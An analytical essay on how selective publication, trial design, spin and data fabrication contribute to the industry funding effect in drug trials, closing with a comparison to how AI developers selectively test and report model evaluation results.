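| Measurement | Rate | Counted per | Period | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fanelli, own conduct | 2% | Researcher | Varied by survey | Admitted |
| Fanelli, colleagues' conduct | 14% | Researcher | Varied by survey | Witnessed |
| Gopalakrishna and colleagues | 8.3% | Researcher | Previous three years | Admitted, with randomised response |
| Carlisle, fatally flawed trials | 8% | Submitted trial | 2017 to 2020 | Detected by an editor |
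| FDA inspections, serious violations of any kind | 2% | Inspected site | 2013 | Detected by inspectors |

A rate per researcher can't be converted into a rate per paper without knowing how many papers each offender fabricated. If 2 percent of scientists each invented the data for one of their 50 papers, 0.04 percent of papers would be fabricated. If they invented the data for all 50, the figure would be 2 percent. Fanelli notes that people caught in misconduct have usually done it more than once, so the true figure probably lies between the two.

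The period a survey covers matters about as much. If a tenth of scientists fabricated data once in a 30-year career, a survey about the past three years would find only about 1 percent. The Dutch estimate of 8.3 percent in three years therefore implies either a very high rate over a whole career or a group of people who offend repeatedly.

Rates per site and per trial differ too, because large trials have many sites. If one site in 100 falsifies data, a single-site trial has a 1 percent chance of containing false data, but a 100-site trial has a 63 percent chance.

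### Company trials and university trials

There are reasons to expect less fabrication in company trials. Sponsors send staff to check the clinics, the FDA receives the raw data, and a doctor who falsifies records can face disqualification or prison. A company that wanted to fake the result of a large trial would have to alter records from many independent clinics without inspectors noticing. It can gain a good deal at much less risk by leaving a failed trial unpublished.

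There is little direct evidence. Bramley, Hulman and Wanstall (2024), in *Risk of bias and problematic trials*, examined 209 of the trials submitted to *Anaesthesia* in the last year of Carlisle's study and classed 35 as "problematic", their term for Carlisle's zombies. Each of the 35 took place at a single centre, whereas companies usually spread their large trials over many. The problematic trials were also less likely to report a possible conflict of interest or to have grant funding, though the difference in funding could easily be due to chance. These findings fit the idea that fabrication is more common in small trials without an outside sponsor, but few of the 209 trials had many centres, and researchers who fabricate data might also fail to declare a conflict.

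Fanelli's surveys give some evidence for the opposite view. After adjustment for differences in method, researchers in medicine and pharmacology reported more misconduct than others, as one would expect if commercial money encouraged it. But they may just be more alert to misconduct. In either case, the comparison is between fields of research, not funders.

Counting detected cases would be misleading, because inspectors concentrate on trials that support applications for new drugs. University trials outside that system could contain more false data and still produce fewer known cases. A fair test would require someone to obtain individual patients' data from a random sample of both kinds of trial and examine them without knowing who had paid. The journal *Anaesthesia* has taken a step towards this. *Ask, and it shall be given you* (Bramley, 2024) reports that, for nine months from June 2023,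 the journal asked for the data and statistical code of every trial it sent to referees.

Even if clinics in company trials often falsified data, this would not necessarily help the company. In a blinded trial, the doctor doesn't know which patients are taking the drug. If the doctor invents a tenth of the trial's patients, perhaps to collect a fee for enrolling them, the invented scores will not differ between drug and placebo, and a true effect of 0.20 will shrink to about 0.18. Such fabrication would work against the funding effect. Falsified data can still help the company if someone breaks the blinding, as inspectors found in the rivaroxaban trial, or if a clinic hides side effects.

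### How far to trust the ratio

Most sources that measured both found selective reporting more common than fabrication, but their estimates of the gap differ widely. The American psychologists' answers give ratios of selective reporting to fabrication from seven to 76. In the Dutch survey, 17.5 percent of researchers to whom the question applied often failed to submit valid negative studies, about twice the 8.3 percent who had fabricated or falsified data. This comparison is biased towards a small ratio, because the team counted even a single act of fabrication but only frequent failures to submit, and used the more protective questioning method only for fabrication and falsification.

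Bramley and colleagues measured both problems in the same 209 trials, so both rates are per trial. The primary outcome in the manuscript differed from the registered one in 30 trials (14 percent), and another 13 had no registered primary outcome to compare. Fatal problems with the data affected 35 (17 percent). In these trials, fabrication or something as serious was about as common as a switched primary outcome. However, the count excludes trials that were never submitted. The team also found far fewer p-values just above 0.05 than just below it, a sign of selection that a comparison with the registry would not necessarily reveal.

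In company trials of new drugs, selective reporting has probably distorted published results more often than fabrication has. Comparisons with the FDA's files found that most unsuccessful trials were missing from the journals or looked successful there, but that the published numbers were mostly accurate. Fabrication could be the more common problem only if inspectors were missing a great many cases in which it changed a trial's result. Nobody can reliably estimate the ratio, though, and for small trials at single hospitals it is unclear which problem is more common.

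### One invented trial can outweigh many hidden ones

Chance limits how far an honest trial's result strays from the true effect, and so limits how much hiding that trial can change an average. Suppose ten trials like those in the earlier examples have a true effect of 0.20, a standard error of 0.10, and results that average exactly 0.20. Leaving out a typical failure, with an effect of 0.12, raises the average of the other nine to 0.21. Replacing one of the ten with an invented trial that shows an effect of 0.50 raises the average of the ten to 0.23. If the invented trial shows an effect of 1.20, the average rises to 0.30, the same inflation of 0.10 that dozens of missing and rewritten trials produced for the older antidepressants.

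Reviewers have found cases where a few false or doubtful trials had this much influence. *Cochrane*, a 2016 article on the organisation's reviews, describes one that credited high doses of the drug mannitol with saving lives after head injuries. The review was rewritten when investigators could not confirm that three of the trials had taken place. Another review, of starch solutions for critically ill patients, changed its conclusions in important ways after seven trials by a single discredited investigator were removed. In the women's health reviews, excluding the untrustworthy trials changed the conclusions or their implications in six of 18.

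Misconduct at one clinic has less effect on the results of a large trial, but it can still change whether a result is statistically significant. In a trial of the blood thinner apixaban, one site in China had apparently altered patients' records. Without that site's data, the drug's advantage in preventing deaths was no longer statistically significant, though it became significant again when the FDA's analysts also excluded 23 other suspect Chinese sites. The drug's label and the articles about the trial continued to use the full data.

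Fabrication can also harm patients directly. Seife describes a researcher who falsified laboratory results to hide a patient's failing kidneys and liver so that the patient could enter a chemotherapy trial. The first dose killed the patient. The researcher went to prison, but the articles on the trial don't mention the fraud or the cause of death.

A reviewer who obtains a hidden trial can add its patients to the analysis, as the reviewers of reboxetine did. Fabricated data contain no real results to recover, and a reviewer can exclude them only after learning that they are false.

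## How much of the funding effect comes from withheld results

Withheld trials, switched outcomes and spin explain the funding effect only if they favour a product more when its maker funds the research. Researchers have measured the funding effect by counting favourable results and by comparing the sizes of reported effects. The economist Tamar Oostrom has estimated how much of it disappears when the average includes the withheld trials.

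### How large the effect is

Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), by Andreas Lundh, Lisa Bero and others, combines 75 papers that compared drug and device studies by funder. In the 25 papers with data on effectiveness results, industry-sponsored studies had favourable results 1.27 times as often as other studies (95 percent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). At that ratio, if half of the other studies favoured a product, about 64 percent of the sponsored ones would. The ratio for favourable conclusions was 1.34. Only four papers had data on side effects, and their combined estimate was too uncertain to show a difference in either direction.

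Sponsored trials did about as well as independent ones on the standard checks for risk of bias, and better on blinding. Reviewers ask, for example, whether the investigators randomised patients properly, followed them to the end or reported outcomes selectively. The review concluded that there is an industry bias that these checks can't explain. But reviewers apply the checks to one trial at a time, so they can't detect a trial that nobody published or a comparison drug that was too weak.

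Selective publication alone could produce a ratio of 1.27. Suppose companies and universities run similar trials, half of which succeed, and the universities publish regardless of the result. If the companies publish all their successes and 57 percent of their failures, about 64 percent of their published trials will be successes, compared with 50 percent for the universities. That is milder selection than researchers found in the FDA's files on the older antidepressants. But companies could also reach this ratio by testing better drugs or comparing them with weaker treatments, so the calculation shows only that withholding could be the cause.

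*Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials* (Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues, 2023) reduced these differences by comparing trials within the same meta-analysis, which usually test similar treatments for the same condition. It divided the odds ratio in commercially funded trials by the odds ratio in the others to get a ratio of odds ratios. A ratio below 1 means the commercial trials report larger benefits. For example, if the other trials find that a drug multiplies the odds of a bad outcome by 0.70, a ratio of 0.90 means the commercial trials find 0.63.

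Across 2,725 trials the ratio was 0.95 (0.85 to 1.06), which is compatible with no funding effect. The ratio depended on how studies defined commercial funding. It was 1.06 in studies that simply recorded who paid, and 0.88 (0.79 to 0.97) in studies that assessed whether the funder could influence the trial. Nejstgaard's team had planned this comparison in advance, and the difference is larger than chance would easily produce. A company's control over a trial may therefore matter more than its funding, though the team asked for confirmation because the result differed from earlier findings.

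A larger project, the Commercial Funding in Trials (COMFIT) study, pools the data behind many such comparisons. *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials*, which Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues presented at the 2022 Peer Review Congress, describes a database of 4,936 trials in 554 meta-analyses. The largest study in it, which supplied 19 percent of the trials, gave a ratio of 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96). The team called this result preliminary and does not appear to have published its main analysis since. More than a third of the trials in the database have no reported funding source, which will limit the final result too.

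By the usual conversion, a ratio of 0.90 is about 0.06 standard deviations. A difference this small is compatible with Cochrane's 1.27 because a small change in the measured effect can make many more trials statistically significant. In the earlier example of trials with a standard error of 0.10, raising the effect from 0.20 to 0.24 raises the share of successes from 52 to 67 percent, a ratio of 1.3.

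Some reviews find no funding effect, or one in the opposite direction. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* reviewed animal experiments on cholesterol-lowering drugs and found an average effect of 1.99 in studies without industry money, against 0.73 in the three with only industry money. A company deciding whether to pay for human trials has good reason to want accurate animal results, while an academic may need a striking result to publish. *Conflicts of Interest and Industry Influence in Randomized Controlled Trials*, a review of 178 hand-surgery trials, found no relationship between conflicts of interest and results that favoured the funder.

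### The same drugs under different sponsors

Trials in one meta-analysis can still test different drugs, so Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, compared trials of the same pair of drugs under different sponsors. One pair was Wyeth's Effexor (venlafaxine) and Eli Lilly's Prozac (fluoxetine). Effexor did better in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, and in one of the three with other funding. A contrast at least this strong would arise by chance about one time in eight, so luck could explain this one case. Oostrom therefore looked for the same pattern across many drugs.

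The antidepressant trials came from *Comparative efficacy and acceptability of 21 antidepressant drugs for the acute treatment* (Cipriani, Furukawa and colleagues, 2018). Cipriani's team had searched regulators' websites and registries and asked manufacturers for unpublished results. The antipsychotic trials came from a similar 2013 review led by Stefan Leucht. Oostrom's main analysis covers 509 published trials with 1,215 arms (groups of patients assigned to one treatment). An arm counts as sponsored if the drug's maker or marketer funded the trial, employed an author, posted the data on its website or appeared in an author's declaration of interests.

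Trials of the antidepressant paroxetine against placebo illustrate the method. In 29 trials that its maker sponsored, 47 percent of patients on paroxetine improved substantially, against 31 percent on placebo, a gap of 16 points. In one trial without the maker's involvement, the figures were 25 and 23 percent, a gap of two points. The difference between the gaps, 14 points, is the estimated effect of sponsorship for this pairing. Oostrom combined all the pairings in a regression, which in simplified form is

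efficacy of an arm = β × S + G + controls + error

S is 1 if the drug's maker sponsored the trial and 0 if not. G is a separate constant for each drug in each pairing, such as paroxetine against placebo. G accounts for how a drug typically performs against a given comparator, so β reflects only differences between trials of the same pairing. The controls are the year of publication and the rating scale.

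Oostrom estimated that sponsorship raised a drug's measured effectiveness by 0.17 standard deviations (0.07 to 0.27). The average arm beat the placebo or weakest arm in its pairing by 0.35, so Oostrom describes a sponsored drug as 49 percent more effective than the same drug without its maker's involvement. Sponsorship also raised the chance that a drug was the most effective in its trial by 28 percentage points, from an average of 39 percent.

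Oostrom's 0.17 is on a different scale from the inflation of 0.10 in the older antidepressant literature, because Oostrom's standard deviation measures the spread of results among arms, while the effect sizes in the FDA comparisons use the spread among patients. The base of 0.35 also includes the placebo or weakest arm in each pairing, which scores zero by definition. Without those arms, the base would roughly double, and sponsorship would add about a quarter to a drug's advantage.

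The estimate held up in several checks, though it shrank in some. It was 0.15 when Oostrom dropped trials published before one of the drugs was approved, and also when declared conflicts of interest no longer counted as sponsorship. It fell to 0.10 without trials from before 1991, according to Oostrom's *Online Appendix*, and also when Oostrom gave large trials more weight. The drop from weighting suggests that the effect was larger in small trials, a pattern that selective publication would produce.

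Sponsorship also mattered more when companies had more at stake. The effect was 0.25 in comparisons between trials funded by rival companies, and 0.16 in comparisons between industry trials and trials without a sponsor. Unlike rival companies, a university has no reason to prefer either drug. The effect was also larger for drugs with more prescriptions and for those that came early in their class. But high sales could result from flattering trials as well as motivate them, and Oostrom's data can't separate the two.

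The main weakness is the small number of independent trials, since only 54 of the 509 published trials had no sponsored arm. Oostrom lists 42 pairings in which one drug's sponsorship varied, and in 31 of them the drug did better with its maker's support. But in 26 of the 42, the figure for the drug without that support comes from a single trial. Sertraline (Zoloft), for example, led fluoxetine by 5 points in its maker's four trials and by 21 points in the one other trial, the opposite of the general pattern.

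### Adding the missing trials

The reviews behind Oostrom's data had recovered 77 unpublished trials. If sponsors publish selectively, good results for a drug should raise the chance of publication more when its maker sponsors the trial. In these data, an arm that performed one standard deviation better was 15 percentage points more likely to come from a published trial if the drug's maker sponsored the trial. For other arms, the increase was 3 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

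Oostrom then recalculated the sponsorship effect with the 77 unpublished trials included. Many more trials have probably never surfaced, so Oostrom used copies of the 77 to stand in for them.

| Trials in the calculation | Arms | Fall in the sponsorship effect | Effect left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published only | 1,215 | None | 0.17 |
| Each known unpublished trial added once | 1,412 | 20% | 0.14 |
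| Each known unpublished trial added four times | 2,003 | About 50% | 0.09 |
| Each added 19 times, to quadruple the sample | 4,958 | About 90% | 0.02 |

The first reduction, 20 percent, is calculated only from trials in the data. The other reductions depend on how many trials are missing and what their results would be.

Each copy of a known unpublished trial moves the average sponsorship effect towards zero, because sponsored drugs had little or no advantage over unsponsored ones in those trials. In the last scenario, copies make up three-quarters of all the arms, so the average effect is necessarily small and the 90 percent figure is largely a consequence of the assumptions. Copying 77 trials also adds no information about the missing ones, and Oostrom calls the exercise a back-of-the-envelope estimate with large standard errors.

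Oostrom's factor of four comes from ClinicalTrials.gov. Sponsors registered 163 antidepressant trials between 2006 and 2010 that met the study's criteria, and the data contained results for 23 percent of them. This could overstate the number of missing results, because the criteria Oostrom lists do not exclude trials that stopped early or never enrolled anyone. The 23 percent figure is also low compared with other fields, since researchers who followed up registered trials found articles for a median of 47 percent. A weighted average fitted to Oostrom's scenarios suggests that the sponsorship effect would fall by about 60 percent if about half of all trials were missing instead of three-quarters.

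To treat that 23 percent as the true share of trials with results, Oostrom has to assume that the registry lists every trial and that the data include every registered trial that will ever be published. The second assumption holds up fairly well. Oostrom checked 314 registered trials missing from the data and found results or publications for only 19. A few more may have appeared later, though 90 percent of published trials came out within five years of registration. The first assumption is harder to check, because a company could have run a trial without registering it. Unregistered trials would raise the number of missing results.

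The riskiest assumption is that the unseen trials resemble the 77 that came to light. Many of the 77 came from company websites, registries and regulators, and regulators' files contain many failed drug trials. The unseen trials probably include many that university researchers never had time to write up, and leaving those out doesn't bias the average. If the unseen trials showed half the sponsorship effect of the published ones, quadrupling the sample would cut the effect by about 40 percent, not 90. But companies might have withheld their worst results, in which case the true reduction would be larger.

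Oostrom takes the missing share from trials registered after 2005, but the average trial in the data was published in 2001, and only 12 percent of arms belong to registered trials. The sponsorship effect was about 0.07 in trials published after 2005 and 0.22 in earlier ones. If a missing share of three-quarters were enough to create a large effect, the later trials should show one. Perhaps the later trials went missing mostly for reasons unrelated to their results, or sponsors withheld even more in the 1980s and 1990s.

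Withheld trials seem to explain at least a fifth of Oostrom's effect, and more likely about half. The share was similar for a related quantity in the FDA comparison of the older antidepressants, where missing trials accounted for about 0.06 of the 0.10 by which journals overstated the drugs' benefit.

### The smaller effect among registered trials

If withholding results causes the funding effect, rules that make withholding harder should reduce the effect. Leading journals required registration for trials that began in or after July 2005, and the effect fell from 0.22 to 0.07 in later publications, which fits this prediction. When Oostrom compared registered with unregistered trials, the effect in registered trials was about zero. The difference between the two groups was significant only at the 10 percent level, because there were few registered trials.

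A drop in outcome switching probably can't explain the fall, because Oostrom used the same outcome for each type of drug, whatever the article emphasised. But registration doesn't by itself make results public, and most of the registered trials in Oostrom's count still had no results in the data. Registration may work by making a missing trial easier to notice.

Other things changed in the same years, such as the 2007 law on posting results, and Oostrom says the data can't separate their influence from that of registration. The old trials also remain in the record. Fluoxetine and sertraline, still among the most common antidepressants, were approved long before registration began, so doctors who look up their trials still find studies from the period when the sponsorship effect was largest.

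### Weak comparators and other choices of design

Oostrom's method compares only trials of the same pair of drugs, so it leaves out any advantage a company gains by choosing a weak comparison drug. To see whether companies did this, Oostrom calculated how effective each comparison drug was in its other trials. When a drug's maker sponsored the trial, the comparison drugs were 0.13 standard deviations less effective than those used in trials of the same drug without its maker's support.

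Weaker comparison treatments added little to the funding effect in these data, though one would expect them to increase it. When Oostrom held only the drug itself fixed and let the comparison treatments vary, the sponsorship effect was 0.18, almost the same as before. A simple comparison of sponsored and unsponsored arms, with no drug held fixed, gave 0.38. That is more than double the estimate for reasons unrelated to bias, because companies chose to fund more effective drugs and placebo arms never count as sponsored.

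Evidence from other fields shows that companies choose different comparisons than other funders do, but not how much this changes results. *Associations between industry involvement and study characteristics* found that 40 percent of registered trials with industry involvement compared a treatment with another active treatment, versus 58 percent of other registered trials. *The Impact of Industry Funding on Randomized Controlled Trials of Biologic Therapies* examined 157 trials in leading journals and found that industry-funded trials were more likely to use a placebo or no comparator and more likely to succeed. *Efficacy of Levetiracetam in Patients With Pediatric Epilepsy* also found a strong association between funder and choice of comparator in 25 trials of an epilepsy drug.

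A placebo can be a fair choice, because regulators ask for placebo-controlled trials. A comparison treatment that doctors already know is inferior is harder to defend. *Use of suboptimal control arms in randomized clinical trials* cites an analysis of 97 cancer drug approvals in the United States from 2013 to 2018. For 16 of them, the supporting trials gave the control group a treatment that guidelines did not recommend or that earlier research had shown to be worse than an available alternative.

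The choice of outcome can affect a trial's result as much as the choice of comparison treatment. A surrogate outcome is a measurement, such as a blood test or a scan, that stands in for what patients care about. *The association of funding source on effect size in randomized controlled trials* analysed trials published from 2013 to 2015. When the primary outcome was a surrogate, the average odds ratio for a favourable result was 3.72 in trials with for-profit funding and about 1.6 in the other two funding groups. For clinical outcomes the gap was much smaller, 1.50 against 1.27. The trials tested different treatments, which could explain part of the gap.

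A company can also make a competing drug look worse by giving it at the wrong dose. Heres and colleagues (2006), in *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, studied trials that compared newer antipsychotics with each other. They removed drug names and doses from the abstracts of 30 company-funded trials. Two physicians who didn't know the sponsor then rated which drug came out ahead, and in 27 of the 30 they chose the sponsor's drug. Trials of the same two drugs reached opposite conclusions under different sponsors.

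Heres and colleagues then read the full reports for possible causes. Several companies that compared their drug with risperidone allowed doses of up to 12 mg a day, although research had suggested that doses above 8 mg caused more side effects without more benefit. The maker of risperidone used 2 to 6 mg in some of its own trials. Makers of competing drugs often capped olanzapine at 15 mg, below the 20 mg that worked best. Some trials raised one drug's dose slowly while starting the other at full strength, which matters in a trial that lasts only a few weeks. Heres and colleagues stress that most of these flaws were subtle and that nothing proves they changed the results. Testing whether a flaw did so would require repeating the trial without it.

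Oostrom also estimated the effect of design by predicting how well each drug should do in each trial, based on the trial's size, length and dose, and its patients' age, sex, severity of illness and dropout rate. If sponsors chose conditions that favoured their drugs, the predictions should be better for sponsored arms. They were better by only 0.006 standard deviations, or 4 percent of the sponsorship effect. The confidence interval runs from −38 to 45 percent, so the recorded features could explain nearly half of the effect, or could have worked against the sponsors.

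Even a precise estimate would have missed much of what Heres's team described. Oostrom recorded the starting dose, but several of the suspicious trials differed in the maximum dose or in how fast the dose rose. The data also lacked the dose for 23 percent of arms and the share of women for 45 percent. Oostrom filled the gaps with averages, which makes real differences harder to detect. Nobody has measured the monitoring patients received, or whether they had already failed to respond to a rival drug. The 4 percent estimate therefore covers only the design features that are easy to record.

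### Switched outcomes and favourable wording

The funding effect Oostrom measured also leaves out most of the bias from outcome switching, because it uses a fixed outcome, such as the share of patients whose depression score fell by at least half. Cipriani's team had unpublished information on 274 of its 522 antidepressant trials, and used it instead of the published article when the two differed. So if an article put a different outcome first, the figure for that trial would not change.

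In the upper scenario, withheld trials explain 90 percent of only one part of the funding effect, the part that remains after Oostrom holds the comparison drug and the outcome fixed. The figure does not cover switched outcomes or the wording of the articles, which doctors also encounter when they read them.

Studies have found little sign that outcome switching differs by funder. Cochrane found no difference in its checks for selective outcome reporting, and most audits of registry entries have found that industry trials depart from their planned outcomes no more often than other trials do. No study has measured whether companies' changes are more self-serving than other researchers' changes, so switching could contribute nothing to the funding effect or a substantial amount.

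Spin is easier to see. In the Cochrane review, sponsored studies were 17 percent less likely than others to draw conclusions that agreed with their own results (confidence interval 2 to 30 percent), though only six papers measured this. Spin can't change an effect size, but it can explain why the risk ratio for favourable conclusions (1.34) is slightly higher than the one for favourable results (1.27).

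The antipsychotic trials suggest that a paper's wording can differ greatly from its data. Leucht, Siafis and colleagues (2024), in *Are the results of open randomised controlled trials comparing antipsychotic drugs*, compared drugs within company-funded trials and found that the sponsor's drug had no advantage on overall symptoms in blinded trials (0.00, with an interval of −0.05 to 0.04). Oostrom's estimate for antipsychotics alone, 0.09, was also too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Yet 90 percent of the abstracts that Heres's team examined favoured the sponsor. *Effectiveness of second generation antipsychotics*, a separate review, reports that the main differences favoured the funder's drug in five of six cases.

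Companies may have emphasised whichever results suited them, but not all of these abstracts were misleading. An abstract can fairly favour a drug because its side effects are milder, and in the blinded trials that Leucht and colleagues analysed, the sponsors' drugs did better on one measure of movement problems. The two studies also covered different trials, so the contrast between them is a sign of spin and selective emphasis but doesn't show how much there was.

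### The division by channel

The table gives the best available estimate for each possible cause of a funding effect. The percentages in the rows for withheld trials and design are shares of Oostrom's effect of 0.17.

| Channel | Best estimate | Study | Measured or left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld trials | 20%, rising to 50% or 90% if many more are missing | Oostrom | 20% measured, the rest extrapolated |
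| Switched outcomes | No clear difference between funders | Cochrane | Frequency measured, influence on results not |
| Spin | Conclusions match results 17% less often | Cochrane | Measured, but outside the 0.17 |
| Design, with the same drugs | 4% (−38 to 45%) | Oostrom | Measured for recorded features only |
| Weaker comparison drugs | Opponents 0.13 standard deviations weaker | Oostrom | Measured, but outside the 0.17 |
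| Falsified data | None | None | Part of whatever is left |

The rows don't add up to 100 percent because some describe frequencies and others effects, and because the channels can overlap. A company that tests its drug against the wrong dose of a rival drug and then publishes only the trials in which that helped has used both design and withholding. Oostrom's figures come only from psychiatric drugs, whose effects doctors measure on subjective scales. The split between channels could be quite different in a field with clearer outcomes, such as survival.

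### Why falsification has no estimate of its own

Oostrom had summary results for each arm, not individual patients' records, and so could not test whether anyone had invented or altered data. Oostrom lists such manipulation among the possible explanations for the part of the effect that withholding and design do not explain, along with errors in reconciling data, unrecorded design features, an underestimate of publication bias, random noise and mean reversion. Mean reversion means that a drug that did unusually well in early trials, often its maker's own, tends to do less well later.

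If the estimates for the other channels are right, falsification can account for no more than the share of the funding effect they leave unexplained. After subtracting 4 percent for design, that share is 6 percent in the scenario with the most missing trials (about 0.01 in Oostrom's units), 46 percent in the middle scenario (about 0.08) and 76 percent when only the known unpublished trials count (about 0.13). The bound is tight only in the first scenario, whose assumptions are the hardest to defend, and the wide interval for the design estimate loosens it further.

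The remainder also limits only the net contribution of falsification, so a small remainder is no evidence that the data are clean. Scores that a doctor invents in a blinded trial dilute the drug's measured effect, which would offset other falsification that helps the sponsor. If university researchers falsify data as often as companies do, and exaggerate the treatment's benefit by the same amount, falsification would add nothing to the funding effect however common it was.

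Another problem with the bound is that adding unpublished trials lowers the average regardless of why the published results were high. Suppose a company published one honest trial and one with altered data, and withheld two honest trials that failed. Adding the failed trials would shrink the sponsor's advantage, and the calculation would attribute the whole reduction to withholding, even though the altered data had caused part of the advantage that disappeared. The share that Oostrom assigns to publication bias could therefore include some of the effect of falsification.

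A direct estimate would need patients' records from trials comparing the same pairs of drugs, some paid for by the drug's maker and some not. Investigators could apply the checks journal editors have used on spreadsheets, remove the trials that failed them, and see how far the sponsorship effect fell. Many pairs have only one trial without the maker's support, so even full access to the records might not give a precise answer for any single drug.

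## What AI developers test and what they publish

Oostrom could estimate how much withheld trials contribute to the funding effect because other researchers had already recovered 77 of them. Outsiders have no comparable collection of unpublished AI model tests and no regulator's file to compare with what a company released. They can look for gaps in what developers publish, and they occasionally learn about some of the unpublished tests.

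### From an internal test to a system card

An internal evaluation is a test of a model's abilities, behaviour or safeguards that a developer runs itself or pays someone else to run. Many are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Staff choose the benchmark, the version of the model and the test conditions, such as the wording of the prompt, the tools the model may use and the number of attempts it gets. They compare the score with those of earlier models or human experts, or with a threshold in the developer's safety policy. When the developer releases the model, it usually publishes some of the results in a system card (also called a model card or model report).

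A drug trial takes months and leaves records at clinics and ethics committees, whereas an AI developer can run a benchmark in hours and repeat it the same day with a different prompt. Developers seldom publish a test plan beforehand, so outsiders usually have nothing to check the published result against.

A developer may leave a result off the card for many reasons. Late in development a company typically has several candidate versions of a model, each better at different tasks, and it has little reason to publish the scores of those it doesn't release. Staff may drop a benchmark because models now answer nearly every question correctly, or rerun a test with a better prompt and report only the later score. They may also withhold a result because they think the details would help criminals or competitors. Most of these reasons are innocent, but an outsider can't tell which one applied.

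A high score on a coding benchmark helps to sell a model, but a high score on a test of whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon may oblige the developer to add safeguards or delay the release. A developer that wanted to look good would therefore publish its highest-scoring attempt at the coding benchmark and its lowest-scoring attempt at the weapons test.

### One public score from 27 private variants

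Outsiders once counted tests that a developer had not announced. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site uses a statistical model to score each AI model from its wins, its losses and the strength of its opponents. A model that leads another by 100 points is expected to win about 64 percent of their matchups.

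The team combined about two million votes, cast up to April 2025, on 243 models from 42 providers. To find models that were not on the public list, it also collected about 5,800 votes from the site between January and March 2025 and worked out which companies the unlisted models belonged to. It attributed 27 private variants to Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and ten to Google. Meta's total was 43 when the team included the site's separate leaderboard for models that handle images. The site let a company test many variants and publish the score of only the one it released. The team found no private models from academic laboratories.

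To see how much a company could gain this way, the researchers submitted the same model twice under different names without telling the site. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between.

Arena, the organisation that runs the leaderboard, replied that the two copies' margins of error overlapped. They did, since each score had a margin of about 20 points either way, and a gap of 17 is ordinary noise. But a company that tests many variants and picks the highest score can benefit from noise. If 27 equally good variants had scores that noisy, the highest would be a little over 20 points too high on average.

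Arena had a stronger objection to the paper's largest number. Singh's team had simulated the gain from private testing and reported about 100 points for ten variants in one passage but about 50 points for 20 variants in another. Arena pointed out that the result depends on how much the variants differ, an amount the researchers had chosen. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, which would raise a model's chance of beating an equal opponent from 50 to about 52 percent.

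Arena also argued that the bias fades as new votes arrive. Suppose a variant scores 20 points too high on its first 2,000 votes and collects 18,000 more after release. Only a tenth of its votes carry the bias, so its score is about two points too high. The inflation therefore matters most just after a release, when a new model gets the most attention. Arena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants at once, it would label the model's score provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes.

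New votes don't remove real differences between versions. A company that releases the version voters like best has earned its score on this leaderboard, and Arena considers helping developers find that version a service. But readers who take the score as a measure of general ability can be misled, because the company's other versions may be about as capable and have scored lower. The software developer Simon Willison was disappointed that Arena's first public reply did not address this, and argued that the unpublished scores would help people judge how good each company is at building models.

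Both sides had an interest in the dispute. Several of Singh's co-authors work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose this in the paper. Arena said its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any provider could use it. It also said it had tested nine such models for Cohere in 2025, at least twice as many as for OpenAI or xAI. At least four of the Cohere models were part of the experiment.

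The study shows that Meta could have chosen a model by its score, and it's hard to think of another reason to put 27 variants on a leaderboard. But the researchers did not have the private variants' scores, so they could not calculate how much Meta gained.

### Who reports the scores

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, assembled 101,955 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks from leaderboards, testing software and contributors. For 98.2 percent of the 49,865 pairs of a model and a benchmark, only one party had reported a result.

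When only one party reports results on a benchmark, that party is often an outsider, such as a university group that runs a leaderboard. Developers were the only source for 15.1 percent of the reporting on agentic benchmarks, in which a model carries out multi-step tasks, and for 0.8 percent of the reporting on safety benchmarks. The low figure for safety probably reflects what the public record contains. For example, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 on a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons, which no outsider could have run.

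Several organisations reported the same measurement in only 181 cases, and in 94 of those their scores differed by more than the study's threshold of 5 percent. The organisations may have used different prompts or settings, and the threshold doesn't account for chance, so these differences don't show that anyone published a flattering score.

Readers often can't find out which settings a tester used. For the 180 pairs where both the developer and an outsider had reported results, the outsiders gave on average 16.6 percent of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, such as how long the model's answers could be, and the developers gave none. Without these settings, readers can't tell whether a developer tried several and reported the best result, or tried only one and didn't think to write it down.

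### Abilities more than risks

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 questions about what they disclose. The average was 40 points out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. The drop doesn't necessarily mean that companies disclosed less, because the researchers had changed most of the questions. Fifty-five were new, nine were unchanged, and some of the others were stricter. The researchers also scored several companies for the first time, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and xAI.

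The number of companies that sent in a report on their own practices also fell, from 14 the year before to seven, and the team had to search for public information on the other six itself. These six included the French company Mistral, whose score fell by 37 points. Some companies did become more secretive. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power it used for training, but in 2025 it did not. The two averages can't show how much of the drop came from such changes.

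The 2025 scores are more useful as a picture of a single year because they separate tests of what a model can do from tests of the harm it could cause.

| What the company discloses | Companies, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Tests of the model's abilities, published at release | 12 |
| Outside parties hired to test for risks | 5 |
| Tests of the model's risks, published at release | 4 |
| Tests of how well its safeguards work | 3 |
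| Code and prompts for repeating the ability tests | 2 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the risk tests | 1 |
| Overlap between the test questions and the training data | 0 |

The four companies that published risk results at release were AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI. Wan's team attributes the gap to incentives, since high ability scores attract customers and published risks could lead to lawsuits.

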